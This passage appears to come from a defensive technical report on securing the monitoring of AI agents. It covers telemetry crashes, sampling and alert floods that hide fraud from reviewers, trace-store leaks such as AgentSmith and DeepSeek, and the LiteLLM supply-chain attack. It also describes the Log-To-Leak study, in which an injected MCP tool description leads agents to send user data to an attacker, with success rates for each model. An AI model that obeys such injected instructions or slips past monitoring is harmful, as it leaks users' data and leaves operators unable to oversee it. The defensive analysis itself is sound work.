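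Other software often limits the damage. OpenTelemetry's JavaScript library also accepted oversized baggage, but Node.js, which runs JavaScript on servers, by default accepts at most 16,384 bytes of headers per request, according to Red Hat's *CVE-2026-54285*. Chainguard's *CGA-6jpp-rr6q-7wpf* lists a packaged version of Langfuse, a platform for tracing language model applications, as affected by the library's flaw, so a weakness in a general telemetry library can reach the tools that operators use to monitor agents.

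A size limit doesn't stop an attack that needs only one short request. OSV's *CVE-2026-59892* (2026) describes a flaw in the JavaScript library's support for Jaeger, a tracing format. Before version 2.9.0, a single malformed header could shut down an application that used this format.

Sending telemetry can also expose an application to attack. Docker Scout's *CVE-2026-39882* reports that the Go library read the collector's entire reply into memory without a size limit, so a hostile collector could crash the application that reported to it. The attack requires an untrusted collector or an attacker who can intercept the connection. Docker Scout's *CVE-2026-40182* describes a similar mistake in OpenTelemetry's .NET library, whose developers had started reading error replies to help operators debug.

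Attackers can also overload the platform that displays the data. Grafana Labs' *Pre-authentication denial of service in the public dashboard query handler* (2026) reports that anyone could exhaust a Grafana dashboard server's memory by sending it a very large request, without logging in. OSV's *CVE-2025-0453* (2025) reports that large batches of queries could occupy every worker process in MLflow, a tool for tracking machine learning experiments, so the server could not respond to other requests. During either failure, an agent could keep working normally while its operator could not see the dashboard or test results.

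The records for these flaws contain no reports of real attacks. CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, rated exploitation of the Grafana flaw as "none" in CIRCL's *CVE-2026-42127* (2026). It knew of demonstration code for the MLflow flaw and for the baggage flaw in version 1.41.0, but of no active attacks on either. This is fairly weak evidence that no attacks happened, because an operator could easily mistake one for an ordinary crash.

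### OpenAI's outage of 11 December 2024

Monitoring can also disable a system without an attacker. On 11 December 2024, OpenAI's API, ChatGPT and the video generator Sora became slow or unavailable, and full recovery took more than four hours. OpenAI's *API, ChatGPT & Sora Facing Issues* (2024) attributes the outage to a new telemetry service and says it was not a security incident.

OpenAI runs its services on hundreds of clusters of servers, which it manages with software called Kubernetes. Each cluster has a control plane, which handles administration, and a data plane, which does the work customers see, such as running models. The new service was meant to collect detailed metrics about the control plane. By mistake, its configuration made every server in a cluster send demanding requests to the control plane, and each request took more work in a larger cluster.

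If n servers each send a request that creates work proportional to n, the total load is proportional to n². As a hypothetical example, a cluster of 2,000 servers would have 400 times the load of a test cluster of 100. This helps explain why OpenAI found no problem when it tested the telemetry service on a staging cluster the day before. Engineers had also checked how much processor time and memory the service would need, but not how much work it would create for the control plane.

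The failure then stayed hidden long enough to spread. Programs in the data plane could run largely without the control plane, but they relied on it to look up one another's network addresses. Each server had stored recent addresses, so most programs kept working until those expired over the next 20 minutes, and the rollout continued in the meantime. The servers then needed new addresses, which put even more load on the control plane.

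| Pacific time | Event |
|---|---|
| 2:51 to 3:20 pm | The change reaches all clusters |
| 3:13 pm | Alerts notify engineers |
| 3:16 pm | Customers notice minor problems, and engineers identify the cause |
| 3:40 pm | The effect on customers is at its worst |
| 4:36 pm | The first cluster recovers |
| 7:38 pm | The last cluster recovers |

The alerts worked, and engineers knew the cause almost immediately. But they needed the control plane to remove the telemetry service, and it was too overloaded to respond. They shrank clusters, blocked access to the control plane's administrative interface and gave the control plane more computing power, until they regained enough control to remove the service.

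OpenAI promised to set up emergency access to the control plane, roll out changes more gradually while also checking the control plane's health, and make customer services less dependent on it. Mauskop, writing for the hosting company Render, argues in *Breaking down OpenAI's outage* (Mauskop, 2024) that a simpler change, a few lines of Kubernetes configuration, could have made the outage much less severe if OpenAI's systems resembled Render's.

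Operators should test new telemetry on a system close to full size, whether or not they use Kubernetes, and measure the load on everything the telemetry touches. They should also pause the rollout for longer than any stored data can hide a failure. OpenAI's rollout took 29 minutes, so a half-hour pause after the first large cluster would probably have exposed the problem before it reached the others.

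### How a flood makes sampling less reliable

A flood of messages can make an operator lose evidence even if the monitoring system doesn't crash. Suppose a shop can store 10,000 traces a day and its agent handles 100,000 tasks, so it keeps 10% of the traces at random. If a fraud leaves 20 traces, the chance that the shop keeps none of them is 0.9^20, or about 12%. If an attacker also sends 900,000 trivial messages on the day of the fraud, the shop can keep only 1% of its traces, and the chance of losing all 20 rises to 0.99^20, or about 82%.

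The shop would probably notice ten times its usual traffic, but that wouldn't bring back the missing traces. If it kept only 1% of traces on ordinary days, the fraudster wouldn't need a flood. At that rate, an attack has to leave 299 traces before the shop has a 95% chance of keeping at least one, and someone still has to recognise that trace as part of an attack.

Keeping every trace may be impractical. Srikumar and Nguyen (2026), in *We Can’t Monitor AI Agents at Scale. Here’s What It Will Take*, give the example of a bank whose agents verify new clients' identities and check their credit histories. They argue that recording every model call, reasoning step and tool call would be too expensive. Several companies may also hold parts of the record without sharing them, so the bank could not get a complete record just by paying for more storage.

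Srikumar and Nguyen note that network security teams also had to adopt sampling, such as by logging one packet in every 1,000. Sampling can work for network traffic because an attack may involve many thousands of packets, but it works much less well for agents, since one trace may contain an entire fraud. If the shop kept one trace in 1,000, it would lose all 20 traces about 98% of the time.

### More alerts than people can read

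An attacker can also hide genuine alerts among false ones. Suppose the shop's reviewers can read 500 alerts a day, which is normally all of them. An attacker triggers thousands of false alerts, raising the day's total to 5,000, of which four are genuine. If the reviewers choose 500 at random, each genuine alert has a 90% chance of going unread. The reviewers have about a 66% chance (0.9^4) of missing all four and about a one in 10,000 chance of reading all four.

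Reading alerts in order of arrival isn't much safer, because 5,000 alerts would take ten days to clear. An attacker who committed the fraud just after sending the flood would have more than a week to move the money. Reviewers could start with the most serious alerts, but this helps only if the attacker can't trigger serious-looking ones. Software could also combine all the alerts from one account into a single item, although an attacker with many accounts could get around this.

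Security teams have this problem even without a deliberate flood. Srikumar and Nguyen report that analysts receive thousands of alerts a day, many of them false, and that 71% of professionals in security operations centres experience burnout. Alerts about agents can also take longer to judge. In the bank example, a reviewer may need to know lending rules to tell a reasonable decision from a discriminatory one.

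AI can do some of the checking, but that costs money too. Anthropic's "constitutional classifiers", which look for outputs that break its rules, originally added 23% to computing costs. Anthropic cut this to about 1% by running a cheap check on everything and an expensive one only on the small share that the cheap check flags. An attack that the cheap check misses would therefore never reach the expensive one. An attacker could also make harmless messages look suspicious, which would send more of them to the expensive check and push the cost back up.

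### Remedies and their costs

| Remedy | Benefit | Cost or weakness |
|---|---|---|
| A quota for each source | One account can't fill the store or the alert queue | An attacker with many accounts has many quotas, and the operator loses records above the limit |
| A cap on label values | Metrics can't use unlimited memory | Metrics lose detail, and junk values may use up the cap before genuine new ones appear |
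| Sampling that favours errors and risky tool calls | The operator keeps more of the traces that matter | Storage costs rise, and the sampler has to hold traces until it knows what they contain |
| Separate capacity for monitoring | A flood of customer requests is less likely to stop the monitoring | The operator pays for computers that are often idle, and a library inside the application still shares its memory |

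If a quota applies to everything, a fraudster could use his up with harmless messages and then request refunds that go unrecorded. The shop should limit only routine details, count what it discards, and record every payment. Quotas, like defenses against false success reports, work better when new accounts are hard to create.

Favouring risky tool calls is probably the most efficient sampling method for the refund agent. If 2% of tasks involve a payment, the shop can keep all of those traces and 1% of the rest. It would store about 3% of all traces, three times as many as with random sampling at 1%, but it would have the trace of every fraudulent refund. At 100,000 tasks a day, 2,000 of the stored traces would involve payments, so the shop would still need fixed rules to pick out the suspicious ones.

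Keeping every error is less safe, because an attacker can easily cause errors, as AIOpsDoom did. The shop could keep all errors up to a limit for each account and sample the rest. Flooding the trace store with payment traces is harder if the payment tool rejects any refund that doesn't match a real order.

Srikumar and Nguyen recommend deciding how closely to monitor each agent by the harm it could cause rather than by the engineering budget. An agent that summarises meeting notes would get less monitoring than one that checks loan applications. This is sensible, but operators can misjudge the risk. An agent that mainly reads and summarises can still do serious damage if it has access to confidential files. Srikumar and Nguyen mention a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that allowed an attacker to steal a user's files by sending an email.

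### Whether an agent should continue without monitoring

When monitoring fails, the operator has to decide whether its agents should keep running. Engineers call continuing "failing open" and stopping "failing closed", and an attacker can exploit either choice. If the refund agent keeps running, a fraudster can overload the monitoring and then ask for refunds. If it stops, anyone who can overload the monitoring can also stop the shop from paying refunds.

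The choice should depend mainly on how much harm the agent could do before someone notices, and whether anyone could undo it. An agent that drafts replies for staff can usually continue, because people still read the drafts. An agent that deletes records or shares confidential files should stop, because it may do permanent harm during even a short gap in monitoring. According to Srikumar and Nguyen, an internal agent at Meta exposed sensitive user and company data for two hours in March 2026 before anyone caught it.

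While monitoring is down, the refund agent could keep answering questions and looking up orders, with the payment tool limiting refunds. If the tool normally allows 200 refunds an hour of up to £40 each, an hour without monitoring could cost the shop £8,000. A total limit of £500 until monitoring returns would still cover at least 12 refunds, and requests beyond that would wait for a person. The payment tool has to enforce this limit, because a customer's message could persuade the agent to ignore it.

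The harm also depends on which records are missing. If the shop already samples its traces, losing all of them for ten minutes may make little difference. Losing the audit log is more serious because the shop needs an entry for every payment. The payment tool could save each entry on its own disk before it sends any money, and it should refuse the payment if the save fails. It could then forward the saved entries when the central log recovers.

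The payment tool also needs a way to detect that monitoring has failed, since an empty dashboard could mean there was nothing to report. The shop could send a test event through the monitoring system every minute and have the tool restrict refunds if none arrives for five minutes. A few test events might get through while the system discards most of the real ones, so the shop should also compare the number of events sent with the number stored.

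Srikumar and Nguyen discuss the objection that companies should restrict what agents can do instead of monitoring them. They reply that restrictions work only against failures that someone predicted, while monitoring can catch failures that no one predicted. That is a good reason to have both, but only the restrictions protect the shop while its monitoring is down.

OpenAI's outage is a reason to allow exceptions to the stopping rule. Its engineers had to remove a telemetry service to restore customer services. If a company's agents stopped whenever any telemetry was missing, a similar repair would keep them offline until engineers had replaced the faulty service. A designated person should be able to restart low-risk agents without the missing telemetry, using controls that don't depend on the overloaded system.

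## Data leaks from trace and log stores: LangSmith, DeepSeek and Mixpanel

Keeping more traces gives an operator better evidence, but it also means a leak can expose more data. Outsiders can reach stored traces and logs through a flaw in the observability platform, an unsecured database, or a supplier that holds a copy.

LangSmith, made by LangChain, is a platform for tracing, testing and evaluating agents. It handles nearly a billion events a day, according to Miggo Security, which found one of the platform's flaws.

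### AgentSmith, a shared agent with a hidden proxy

LangSmith includes a public library where developers share prompts and ready-made agents. A shared agent's settings could include the address of the server that received its language model requests. This setting helped developers test a prompt on different models, but an agent's author could also enter the address of a server they controlled. Noma Security found the flaw and named it AgentSmith.

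When another developer clicked "Try It", her prompt went to the attacker's server. The Hacker News (2025) reports that he could capture her OpenAI key and any documents, images or voice recordings she supplied. His server could forward the request to the real model and return its answer, so she would notice nothing unusual. If she copied the agent into her company's workspace, the hidden setting was copied too and the leak continued.

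The attacker could also use the stolen key to run up charges for the victim's company. Hackread's *AgentSmith Flaw in LangSmith's Prompt Hub Exposed User API Keys, Data* adds that the attacker's server could change the model's answers. A developer evaluating the agent would then be scoring text the attacker had written.

Noma reported the AgentSmith flaw on 29 October 2024, LangChain fixed it on 6 November, and it became public in June 2025. According to Hackread, neither company found evidence of exploitation. LangChain said the flaw affected only people who used a malicious public agent, not private agents or the core platform. AgentSmith therefore exposed new requests but gave no access to traces LangSmith already held.

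Press reports give the flaw a severity of 8.8 out of 10 on CVSS, the usual scale for security flaws. BeyondMachines' *LangChain patches vulnerability called "AgentSmith" that exposed API Keys and user data* notes that the flaw has no CVE, so no official record supports that score.

As part of the fix, LangSmith warns users who copy an agent with a custom proxy. The Hacker News does not mention any clean-up of existing copies, so a company that copied a public agent before November 2024 should check its settings.

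### How a malicious page could capture a LangSmith session

The second flaw, CVE-2026-25750, was in LangSmith Studio, a web page where developers work with their agents. Some developers run parts of the system on their own machines, so Studio accepted a setting in its web address that told it which server to contact. It did not check whether the user had approved that server. An attack would have worked like this:

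1. A developer who is signed in to LangSmith visits a page that the attacker controls or has tampered with.
2. The page makes her browser open Studio, with the attacker's server as the one to contact.
3. Studio sends its requests to that server, including her session token, a temporary credential that proves she has signed in.
4. The attacker uses the token to act as her on LangSmith.

She never types a password, so a rule against entering passwords on unfamiliar sites would not protect her.

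The token expired after five minutes, but a program can download many traces in that time, and the attacker could try again if the victim opened another malicious link. The attacker could do whatever the victim's account allowed, such as reading traces, changing settings or deleting projects. Miggo says that traces often keep the raw details of tool calls even when a company masks some inputs and outputs. Those details could include database queries, customer records and source code.

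MITRE's official record, *LangSmith Studio has URL Parameter Injection Vulnerability that Enables Token Theft* (2026), gives the vulnerability a score of 8.5, which counts as high. Some other pages show 8.1. Aqua Security's *CVE-2026-25750* (2026) attributes the lower score to NVD, which used an older version of the scale.

Miggo reported the flaw on 1 December 2025. Miggo dates the fix for LangSmith's cloud service to both 15 and 20 December, and the fix for the self-hosted version to 20 December. Studio now contacts only servers that the customer has approved. LangChain published an advisory on 7 January 2026, and the CVE record followed on 4 March.

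LangChain found no evidence of exploitation, and CISA's entry in the CVE record lists none. But LangChain might have had trouble spotting an attack, because the browser would have sent the token straight to the attacker, whose later requests would have carried a valid credential. Only details such as an unfamiliar network address might have distinguished those requests from legitimate ones.

### Other ways into LangSmith

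0xn3va's *Chaining service key leakage and path confusion in LangSmith (Resolved)* describes a flaw that did not require a victim to click anything. LangSmith's agent-hosting service sent the user's browser an internal key of the kind that LangSmith's own components used to identify themselves to one another. A traffic filter was supposed to block outside requests to the internal addresses where the key worked, but the filter and the program behind it interpreted one encoded character differently, so the researcher's requests got through.

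The researcher could then read and change other customers' agent deployments, including stored credentials for outside services. Those customers' passwords and access rules did not prevent this. 0xn3va reported the flaw on 30 November 2025, a day before Miggo reported the one in Studio. LangChain fixed it the same day and found no evidence of exploitation.

In both AgentSmith and the Studio flaw, an outsider could choose where LangSmith sent private data. The software library that connects applications to LangSmith has had the same problem twice. NVD describes a flaw that let an attacker use a baggage header to name extra servers, and the library would send them the trace data. OSV describes another, in which an application that loaded a malicious shared prompt could send its model traffic through an attacker's server. GitLab warns that a company's own prompts carry a similar risk if an attacker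 gets into an account that can edit them.

An operator can reduce this risk by letting its servers connect only to approved addresses. This would have stopped the library from sending traces to a stranger, but not the Studio attack, which ran in the developer's browser.

### DeepSeek's open log database

Attackers can steal data without exploiting a software flaw if the store holding it has no access controls. In January 2025, the cloud security company Wiz examined the public servers of DeepSeek, a Chinese AI developer whose R1 model was attracting worldwide attention. The researchers listed about 30 of DeepSeek's internet addresses, looked for unusual open connections, and within minutes found a database that anyone could use without a password.

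One table contained more than a million log entries dating from 6 January. They included users' chats and API keys in plain text, along with details of DeepSeek's internal systems. Wiz doesn't say how many users' chats were exposed, so they may not have included every DeepSeek conversation.

Visitors also had full control over the database. An intruder could probably have changed or deleted log entries as well as copied them, so the logs were no longer reliable evidence of what had happened. Wiz says an attacker might also have been able to read passwords and files from the server, depending on the database's configuration. Its researchers did not try this, for ethical reasons.

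DeepSeek secured the database promptly after Wiz reported it. Wiz published the discovery on 29 January, and Fortune (2025) then covered it. Wiz does not say whether anyone else had found the database first. Finding it took the researchers so little time and skill that DeepSeek had good reason to replace every key in the logs, even without evidence of theft.

### The breach at Mixpanel

In the Mixpanel case, an attacker did take data. OpenAI used Mixpanel, an analytics company, to study how people used the website for its API, the service that connects developers' software to OpenAI's models. SiliconANGLE's *Mixpanel breach compromises some OpenAI API users' account data* (2025) reports that the attacker got in with a deceptive text message and that Mixpanel detected the intrusion on 8 November 2025. OpenAI gives the date as 9 November.

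OpenAI's *What to know about a recent Mixpanel security incident* (2025) says the attacker exported a dataset that may have included users' names, email addresses, approximate locations, browsers, operating systems, referring websites, and user or organisation IDs. The dataset contained no chats, API requests, passwords, API keys, session tokens or payment details. The attacker therefore learned who some of OpenAI's customers were, but not what they had asked its models or what their agents had done.

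Mixpanel gave OpenAI the affected dataset on 25 November, and OpenAI announced the breach the next day. On 19 December, OpenAI clarified that the breach also affected some ChatGPT users who had submitted help requests or signed in to the API website. It said it had notified them along with everyone else affected. OpenAI stopped using Mixpanel and began further security reviews of its suppliers.

OpenAI warned that criminals could use the data to write convincing phishing messages. A list of developers' names and email addresses would help an attacker who needs a developer to open a malicious link, as in the Studio attack. There is no report that anyone used the data that way.

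OpenAI could have reduced the harm by sending Mixpanel only a random identifier for each user and keeping the matching names itself. Mixpanel could still have counted visits and followed one user through the site.

### Which defences would have helped

| Defence | AgentSmith | LangSmith Studio | DeepSeek | Mixpanel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Redaction before sending telemetry | No | Yes | Yes | Yes, if it removed names and email addresses |
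| Short retention | No | Partly | Partly | Perhaps, depending on the data's age |
| Access by role | No | Partly | No, because the database required no login | Unlikely |
| Self-hosting | Only if staff avoided the public library | No | No, because DeepSeek left its own database open | Yes, if OpenAI secured its own system |

These judgements are based on the published accounts, since nobody has tested the defences against the original attacks. Most of the defences would not have stopped AgentSmith, because it captured requests on their way to the model. A developer who removed every secret from her traces could still have sent those secrets to the attacker in her requests.

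### Redaction and its failures

Redaction means removing or replacing sensitive content. It works best inside the application, before any data goes to the platform, because a platform that hides a field on screen may still store the original. Miggo also recommends cleaning data before it reaches the monitoring system.

Software can recognise many API keys and card numbers by their format. It is much less reliable at spotting a trade secret in an email or a customer's remark about her illness. Leaving the whole message out of the log is safer but also removes the harmless parts.

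Redaction can also fail without the operator noticing. NVD's *CVE-2026-41182 Detail* describes how LangSmith's library failed to redact some model outputs even when the operator had chosen to hide them. Many applications stream an answer, showing it piece by piece as the model writes it. The library hid the finished answer but also recorded each piece as a separate, unredacted event, so anyone who could read the trace could put the answer back together.

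OSV's *CVE-2026-41182* (2026) rates the flaw 5.3 (medium). Version 0.5.19 of the JavaScript library and version 0.7.31 of the Python library fix it. Updating protects only new traces, so an operator who relied on the setting should also find and delete old traces that contain streamed answers.

The redaction code can itself introduce a vulnerability. NVD's *CVE-2026-40190 Detail* reports that an attacker who controlled field names in data passing through the JavaScript library's anonymiser could alter objects throughout the application. Version 0.5.18 fixed this but still had the streaming flaw.

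The shop can check its redaction with a test like the one for missing audit entries. The shop sends the refund agent a made-up customer name and a fake access key, then searches the entire stored trace for both. It should repeat the test with streaming on and off, and with requests that cause errors, because error messages often quote the input.

### Retention and access by role

Deleting logs sooner reduces how much a thief can take in one visit. DeepSeek's log covered about three weeks, so if entries had arrived at a steady rate, a seven-day limit would have cut a million entries to roughly 300,000. A thief could still have taken every key from the past week, and could have copied everything by returning each week.

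Vendors can help by deleting old data unless the customer chooses otherwise. Notes from Arize, an observability software company, list a 2026 change as "Default to apply retention", which suggests the company is moving in that direction.

Role-based access lets each employee read only what her job requires. In the Studio attack, a thief gained only the permissions of the person whose token he stole. If she could read only the refund agent's traces, he could not have read the traces of the shop's payroll agent. An administrator's token would have given him much more access.

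Roles that limit who can read traces are less useful when the platform lets unexpected data into them, and operators should allow for this when they set access rules. NVD's *CVE-2026-59152 Detail*, published in July 2026, describes a flaw in LangSmith's library that let an outside request make an application server attach one of its own files to a trace. A contractor with permission to read traces could then have read that file without having access to the server. Version 0.8.18 of the library fixed the flaw.

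### Self-hosting and safer defaults

Some operators run the observability platform on their own servers so that no supplier holds their traces. This removes the risk of a supplier breach like Mixpanel's, and probably the risk from flaws like the one 0xn3va found, which exposed many customers through one shared service.

An operator who self-hosts takes on the supplier's security work. The Studio flaw also affected self-hosted LangSmith, and each of those customers had to install the update. Miggo points out that LangChain could fix the cloud service for everyone at once. A self-hosting customer who waited for the CVE record would have stayed vulnerable for more than ten weeks after the patch came out. Self-hosting suits an operator whose staff install updates quickly and check which systems are reachable from the internet. A small operator without such staff may be safer with a good supplier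 and strict redaction.

Safer defaults help most where nobody has time to review the settings. Arize also makes Phoenix, an observability platform that operators can host themselves. Arize's notes dated 2 November 2026, which cover versions 20.27.0 to 21.0.0, list "Authentication by Default" as a breaking change, meaning one that may require customers to alter their setup. As the name suggests, the change requires users to sign in by default, a protection DeepSeek's database lacked. Operators with older versions should check that sign-in is on.

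An earlier change, released in Phoenix 19.0.0 in July 2026, prevents anyone from using one API key to create another, according to Arize. Before that, a thief could use a stolen key to create a second one and keep access after the operator cancelled the first. Signed-in users can still create keys for their own accounts, so the change might not stop a thief who steals a session token.

### What an investigator still needs

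Deleting content from traces protects customers but can remove the evidence needed to explain an incident. Suppose a courier's delivery note contains a prompt injection and the refund agent pays out £400. If the shop has removed the results of all tool calls, the trace shows only that the agent read a note and then made a payment, so an investigator can't tell whether the note tricked the agent or the agent made a mistake.

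Deleting logs quickly causes trouble when people learn about a flaw late. In June 2025, *Vulnerability in Public Repository Could Enable Hijacked LLM Responses* (Alger, 2025) quoted a security director who advised anyone who had used a malicious AgentSmith proxy to replace their keys and review their logs. LangChain had fixed the flaw more than seven months earlier. A company that deleted its logs after 30 days could still replace its keys, but it would have had no logs from before the fix.

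The conflict is easiest to resolve for passwords and access keys. An investigator needs to know which key leaked but doesn't need the key itself. The shop can replace each key with a fingerprint, a short code calculated from it, and later compare that code with the fingerprints of its current keys. For phone numbers, the calculation should include a secret that the shop stores elsewhere. Otherwise, a thief could calculate the fingerprint of every possible number and find the matches.

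Text from outsiders is harder to replace because its exact wording may be the evidence. The shop could keep the time, tool, amount and account for each refund for a year. It could encrypt the conversations, store them separately and delete them after 90 days. Only a few investigators could open them, and the audit log would record each access. If an alert or complaint arrived, the shop would suspend deletion of the conversations involved.

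The right period depends on how long problems usually take to surface. If most customers who dispute a refund do so within 60 days, deleting the conversations after 30 would destroy much of the evidence the shop is likely to need. Keeping them for five years would add a lot of risk for the sake of a few late cases. With a 90-day limit, the shop would still lose the conversation behind any fraud it discovered later, but it would know when the agent had paid and to which account.

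## Compromised components that see an agent's traffic

AgentSmith secretly sent developers' requests through an attacker's server. Many operators choose to send their agents' requests through an intermediary, called a gateway or router, because it lets them use models from several companies through one connection. LiteLLM is a popular open-source gateway that people can also install as a library inside an application. It is usually installed 15 to 20 million times a week, according to the *Incident Report* (2026) from PyPI, the public index from which Python programmers download packages. In March 2026, attackers used PyPI to publish two malicious versions of LiteLLM.

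### What a gateway can read and change

Suppose the shop's refund agent sends its requests through a gateway, each with a key that the gateway issued. As *The Proxy Knows Too Much* (2026) explains, the gateway checks this key, chooses one of the operator's accounts with a model provider, attaches that account's key and forwards the request. It then returns the model's answer and records the usage. Encryption protects the connections on either side, but the gateway holds the prompt, the answer, and every tool input and output in plain text.

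A gateway can also supply the operator's telemetry. LiteLLM's *New Relic*, for example, explains how to connect the gateway to a commercial monitoring service.

A malicious gateway could change both what an agent does and what the operator sees. If a shop's model asks for a £40 refund and the gateway changes the amount to £400, the agent pays £400. The agent's trace would show a request for £400, so the shop would probably blame the model. If the shop relied on the gateway's records instead, the gateway could report £40. To find where the amount changed, the shop would have to compare the model provider's records with the payment provider's.

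Some gateways tamper with traffic. *Where Is the Cost of Third-Party API Routers in Agentic Software Development?* (2026) cites a study by Liu and colleagues of 428 commodity routers. Nine of them inserted malicious tool calls, and 18 of them misused credentials that passed through. The risk is greatest when an agent can run tool calls without human approval. These figures are counts of routers, so they don't show how many customers or how much traffic was affected.

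### How the Trivy compromise reached LiteLLM

The attack on LiteLLM apparently began with Trivy, an open-source scanner that developers use to find security flaws in their software. According to *Ongoing Investigation and Continued Remediation* (2026) by Aqua, the company that maintains Trivy, attackers stole an access token in late February by exploiting a misconfiguration in the project's automation. The Trivy team disclosed this on 1 March and replaced its credentials, but missed some. On 19 March the attackers used the access they still had to publish a malicious version of Trivy.

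The attackers also tampered with older versions. Many projects run Trivy as a ready-made step in GitHub's automation service and choose the version by its tag, a label that Trivy's maintainers can move. The attackers moved 76 of the 77 tags for one such step to malicious code. A project that had used the same trusted version for years would have run the attackers' code without changing anything. The code stole credentials before running the real scan, so the results looked normal.

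LiteLLM used Trivy to scan code in its release process. *Security Townhall Updates* (Dholakia and Jaff, 2026) identifies three weaknesses in that process: it downloaded Trivy without specifying a version, all its steps shared one environment, and that environment contained long-lived credentials for publishing LiteLLM. Trivy could therefore read those credentials, even though it only needed to scan code.

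On 24 March the attackers uploaded the malicious LiteLLM versions to PyPI, bypassing the normal release process. LiteLLM found no malicious code in its main source code. Dholakia and Jaff, who run the company, say they currently understand the attack to be linked to Trivy. Datadog's *LiteLLM and Telnyx compromised on PyPI* (2026) also traces the attack to the campaign that began with Trivy on 19 March.

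### What the malicious versions stole

According to LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026), version 1.82.7 contained malicious code in the gateway's server program. Version 1.82.8 added a file that Python runs whenever any Python program starts, so the malware could run even if nobody was using LiteLLM.

FutureSearch's *litellm 1.82.8 Supply Chain Attack on PyPI (March 2026)* (2026) reports that the second version collected cloud credentials, database passwords, keys for logging in to other machines, command histories and cryptocurrency wallets. It encrypted them and sent them to a web address that resembled LiteLLM's own. Where it found a Kubernetes credential, it also read all the cluster's secrets and tried to install a backdoor on every server in it.

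The known harm was credential theft. A gateway's position would also have allowed the malware to read or change the prompts, answers or logs passing through it, but none of these accounts reports that this happened.

An attacker could use stolen credentials to access an agent's records even after the malicious package was removed. If a machine held a key to the observability platform, the attacker might have been able to read traces or submit false ones, depending on the key's permissions. LiteLLM therefore told affected users to replace every credential on the machine. Trivy's maintainers had earlier missed a few credentials, which showed the danger of replacing only some of them.

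The attack did not affect customers who ran LiteLLM's official Docker image, a ready-made package containing the gateway and the software it needs, because the image used fixed versions. It was more likely to affect developers, automated builds and applications that installed LiteLLM from PyPI. Some developers may not have known they were using LiteLLM, because another package had installed it.

### The crash that exposed the malware

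FutureSearch, which sells an AI research service, found the malware when an engineer's computer crashed. A plugin in Cursor, an AI code editor, had installed LiteLLM as a dependency. The malware started another Python program, which triggered the malware again, and the copies multiplied until the computer crashed. Without this bug in the malware, the theft might have continued longer.

FutureSearch reported the package to PyPI and emailed LiteLLM's maintainers, while users followed the problem in a public GitHub discussion. The project owner's account then closed the discussion as "not planned", and hundreds of bots filled it with spam. FutureSearch concluded that the attackers had very likely taken over the maintainer's accounts.

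LiteLLM says the malicious versions were available for about 40 minutes from 10:39 UTC, but PyPI says 2 hours and 32 minutes passed between upload and quarantine. PyPI's figure is more credible because PyPI runs the index. It also received the first report 1 hour and 19 minutes after the upload, so by LiteLLM's figure the quarantine would have come before anyone had reported the problem. LiteLLM advises users to check anything installed between 10:39 and 16:00, which covers both periods.

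People and automated systems downloaded the malicious versions more than 119,000 times. LiteLLM's usual rate of about 1,700 installs a minute would have produced about 258,000 in that time, so roughly 46% of installs took the newest version automatically. There were probably far fewer victims than downloads, since an automated build may download the same package many times.

### Log-To-Leak and the extra logging call

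An attacker who can get the agent to send him the data doesn't need to compromise a gateway. In *Log-To-Leak*, Hu, Fan and colleagues (2026) tested this with tools connected through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting agents to outside services. The attacker put a prompt injection in one tool's written description, which the model reads to decide when and how to use the tool.

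The text contained instructions for the agent to finish the user's task and then log the exchange by calling a second tool, which the attacker also controlled. A successful call could send the attacker the user's request, the name of the service that handled it, the service's response and the agent's answer.

For the shop, the malicious tool might be an outside supplier's parcel tracker. The customer would get her £40 and a normal reply, but the supplier would also receive her complaint and the payment tool's response.

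The call looks harmless because software routinely keeps logs, and the description can give an ordinary reason, such as compliance or debugging. The operator has already approved the supplier's server, and the user still gets an answer. Bishop Fox's *Otto Support* notes that several other kinds of attack on MCP servers also consist of legitimate tool calls. Its practice server keeps a basic log and a full audit log, so readers can compare what an investigator could recover from each. If the shop's log recorded only tool names and whether each call succeeded, this attack would appear as one more successful logging call.

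Hu and colleagues ran 555 requests through four models and five services. The table shows how often the agent made the extra call at the right point, after its last legitimate call.

| Model | GitHub | Mapbox | PayPal | YFinance | Playwright |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-4o | 62.6% | 77.1% | 86.0% | 84.0% | 78.7% |
| GPT-5 | 100% | 100% | 100% | No valid test | No valid test |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 99.5% | 99.9% | 96.2% | 99.5% | 100% |
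| GPT-OSS-120B | 84.9% | 86.6% | 95.2% | 89.6% | 93.5% |

GPT-5 has no valid result for the last two services because it never produced a correctly formatted tool call there, even without an attack. In the other 18 combinations, between 77% and 96% of the logged fields were accurate when the attack succeeded.

The attack usually had little effect on the user's task. In 16 of the 18 combinations, the completion rate changed by less than seven percentage points. The small change is less informative for six of these, because the agents completed only 11% to 22% of the YFinance and Playwright tasks even without an attack. The other two combinations both used GPT-5, whose completion rate fell from 72% to 51% on GitHub and from 51% to 33% on Mapbox, so an operator who tracked task success might have noticed a problem.

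Tracking an agent's usage costs would not reliably reveal the attack. The attack increased the amount of text GPT-4o processed on GitHub by about a third, but it reduced usage in five of the 18 combinations.

These were laboratory tests, and all four models date from 2024 or 2025. Hu and colleagues also reproduced the attack in Cursor with GPT-5.1 and in Claude Desktop with Claude Sonnet 4.5. This shows that the attack could work in ordinary products, but not how often. In every case, someone first had to enable the attacker's server, and the software had to allow the logging call without separate approval.

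### Why the host should authorise each tool call

Hu and colleagues tried several defences against the attack on GPT-4o and GitHub. Prompt sandwiching, which repeats the user's request after untrusted text, reduced the attack's success rate only from 62.6% to 59.6%. DataSentinel, which caught few of AIOpsDoom's planted texts, marked all 100 malicious descriptions as safe. Another detector caught 91 of the 100 but also flagged 86% of harmless descriptions, so with 20 legitimate tools the shop could expect about 17 false alarms.

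They recommend that the host, the application that runs the agent, decide whether to allow extra tool calls. The refund agent's host could allow only the order lookup, courier note, refund policy, payment and reply tools. This would block the logging call regardless of the reason given in the description.

A list of permitted tools would be less effective if the attacker disguised the logging call as part of a necessary tool. For example, a parcel tracker might take the whole conversation as input along with the tracking number. The host should therefore also check what the agent sends, and let the tracker receive only the tracking number.

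### Which defences would have limited each case

These judgements follow from the published accounts and assume that each operator had the defence in place beforehand.

| Defence | Trivy malware in LiteLLM's release process | Malicious LiteLLM versions on users' machines | Log-To-Leak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pinned versions | Yes, if pinned to exact code | Yes | No, if the tool was malicious when approved |
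| Signed releases | Only if the process checked signatures | Only if genuine releases carried signatures and users checked them | No |
| Restricted outbound connections | Partly | Partly | No, because the operator approved the attacker's server |
| Separate credentials | Yes, if the scanner could not read publishing keys | Partly | No |
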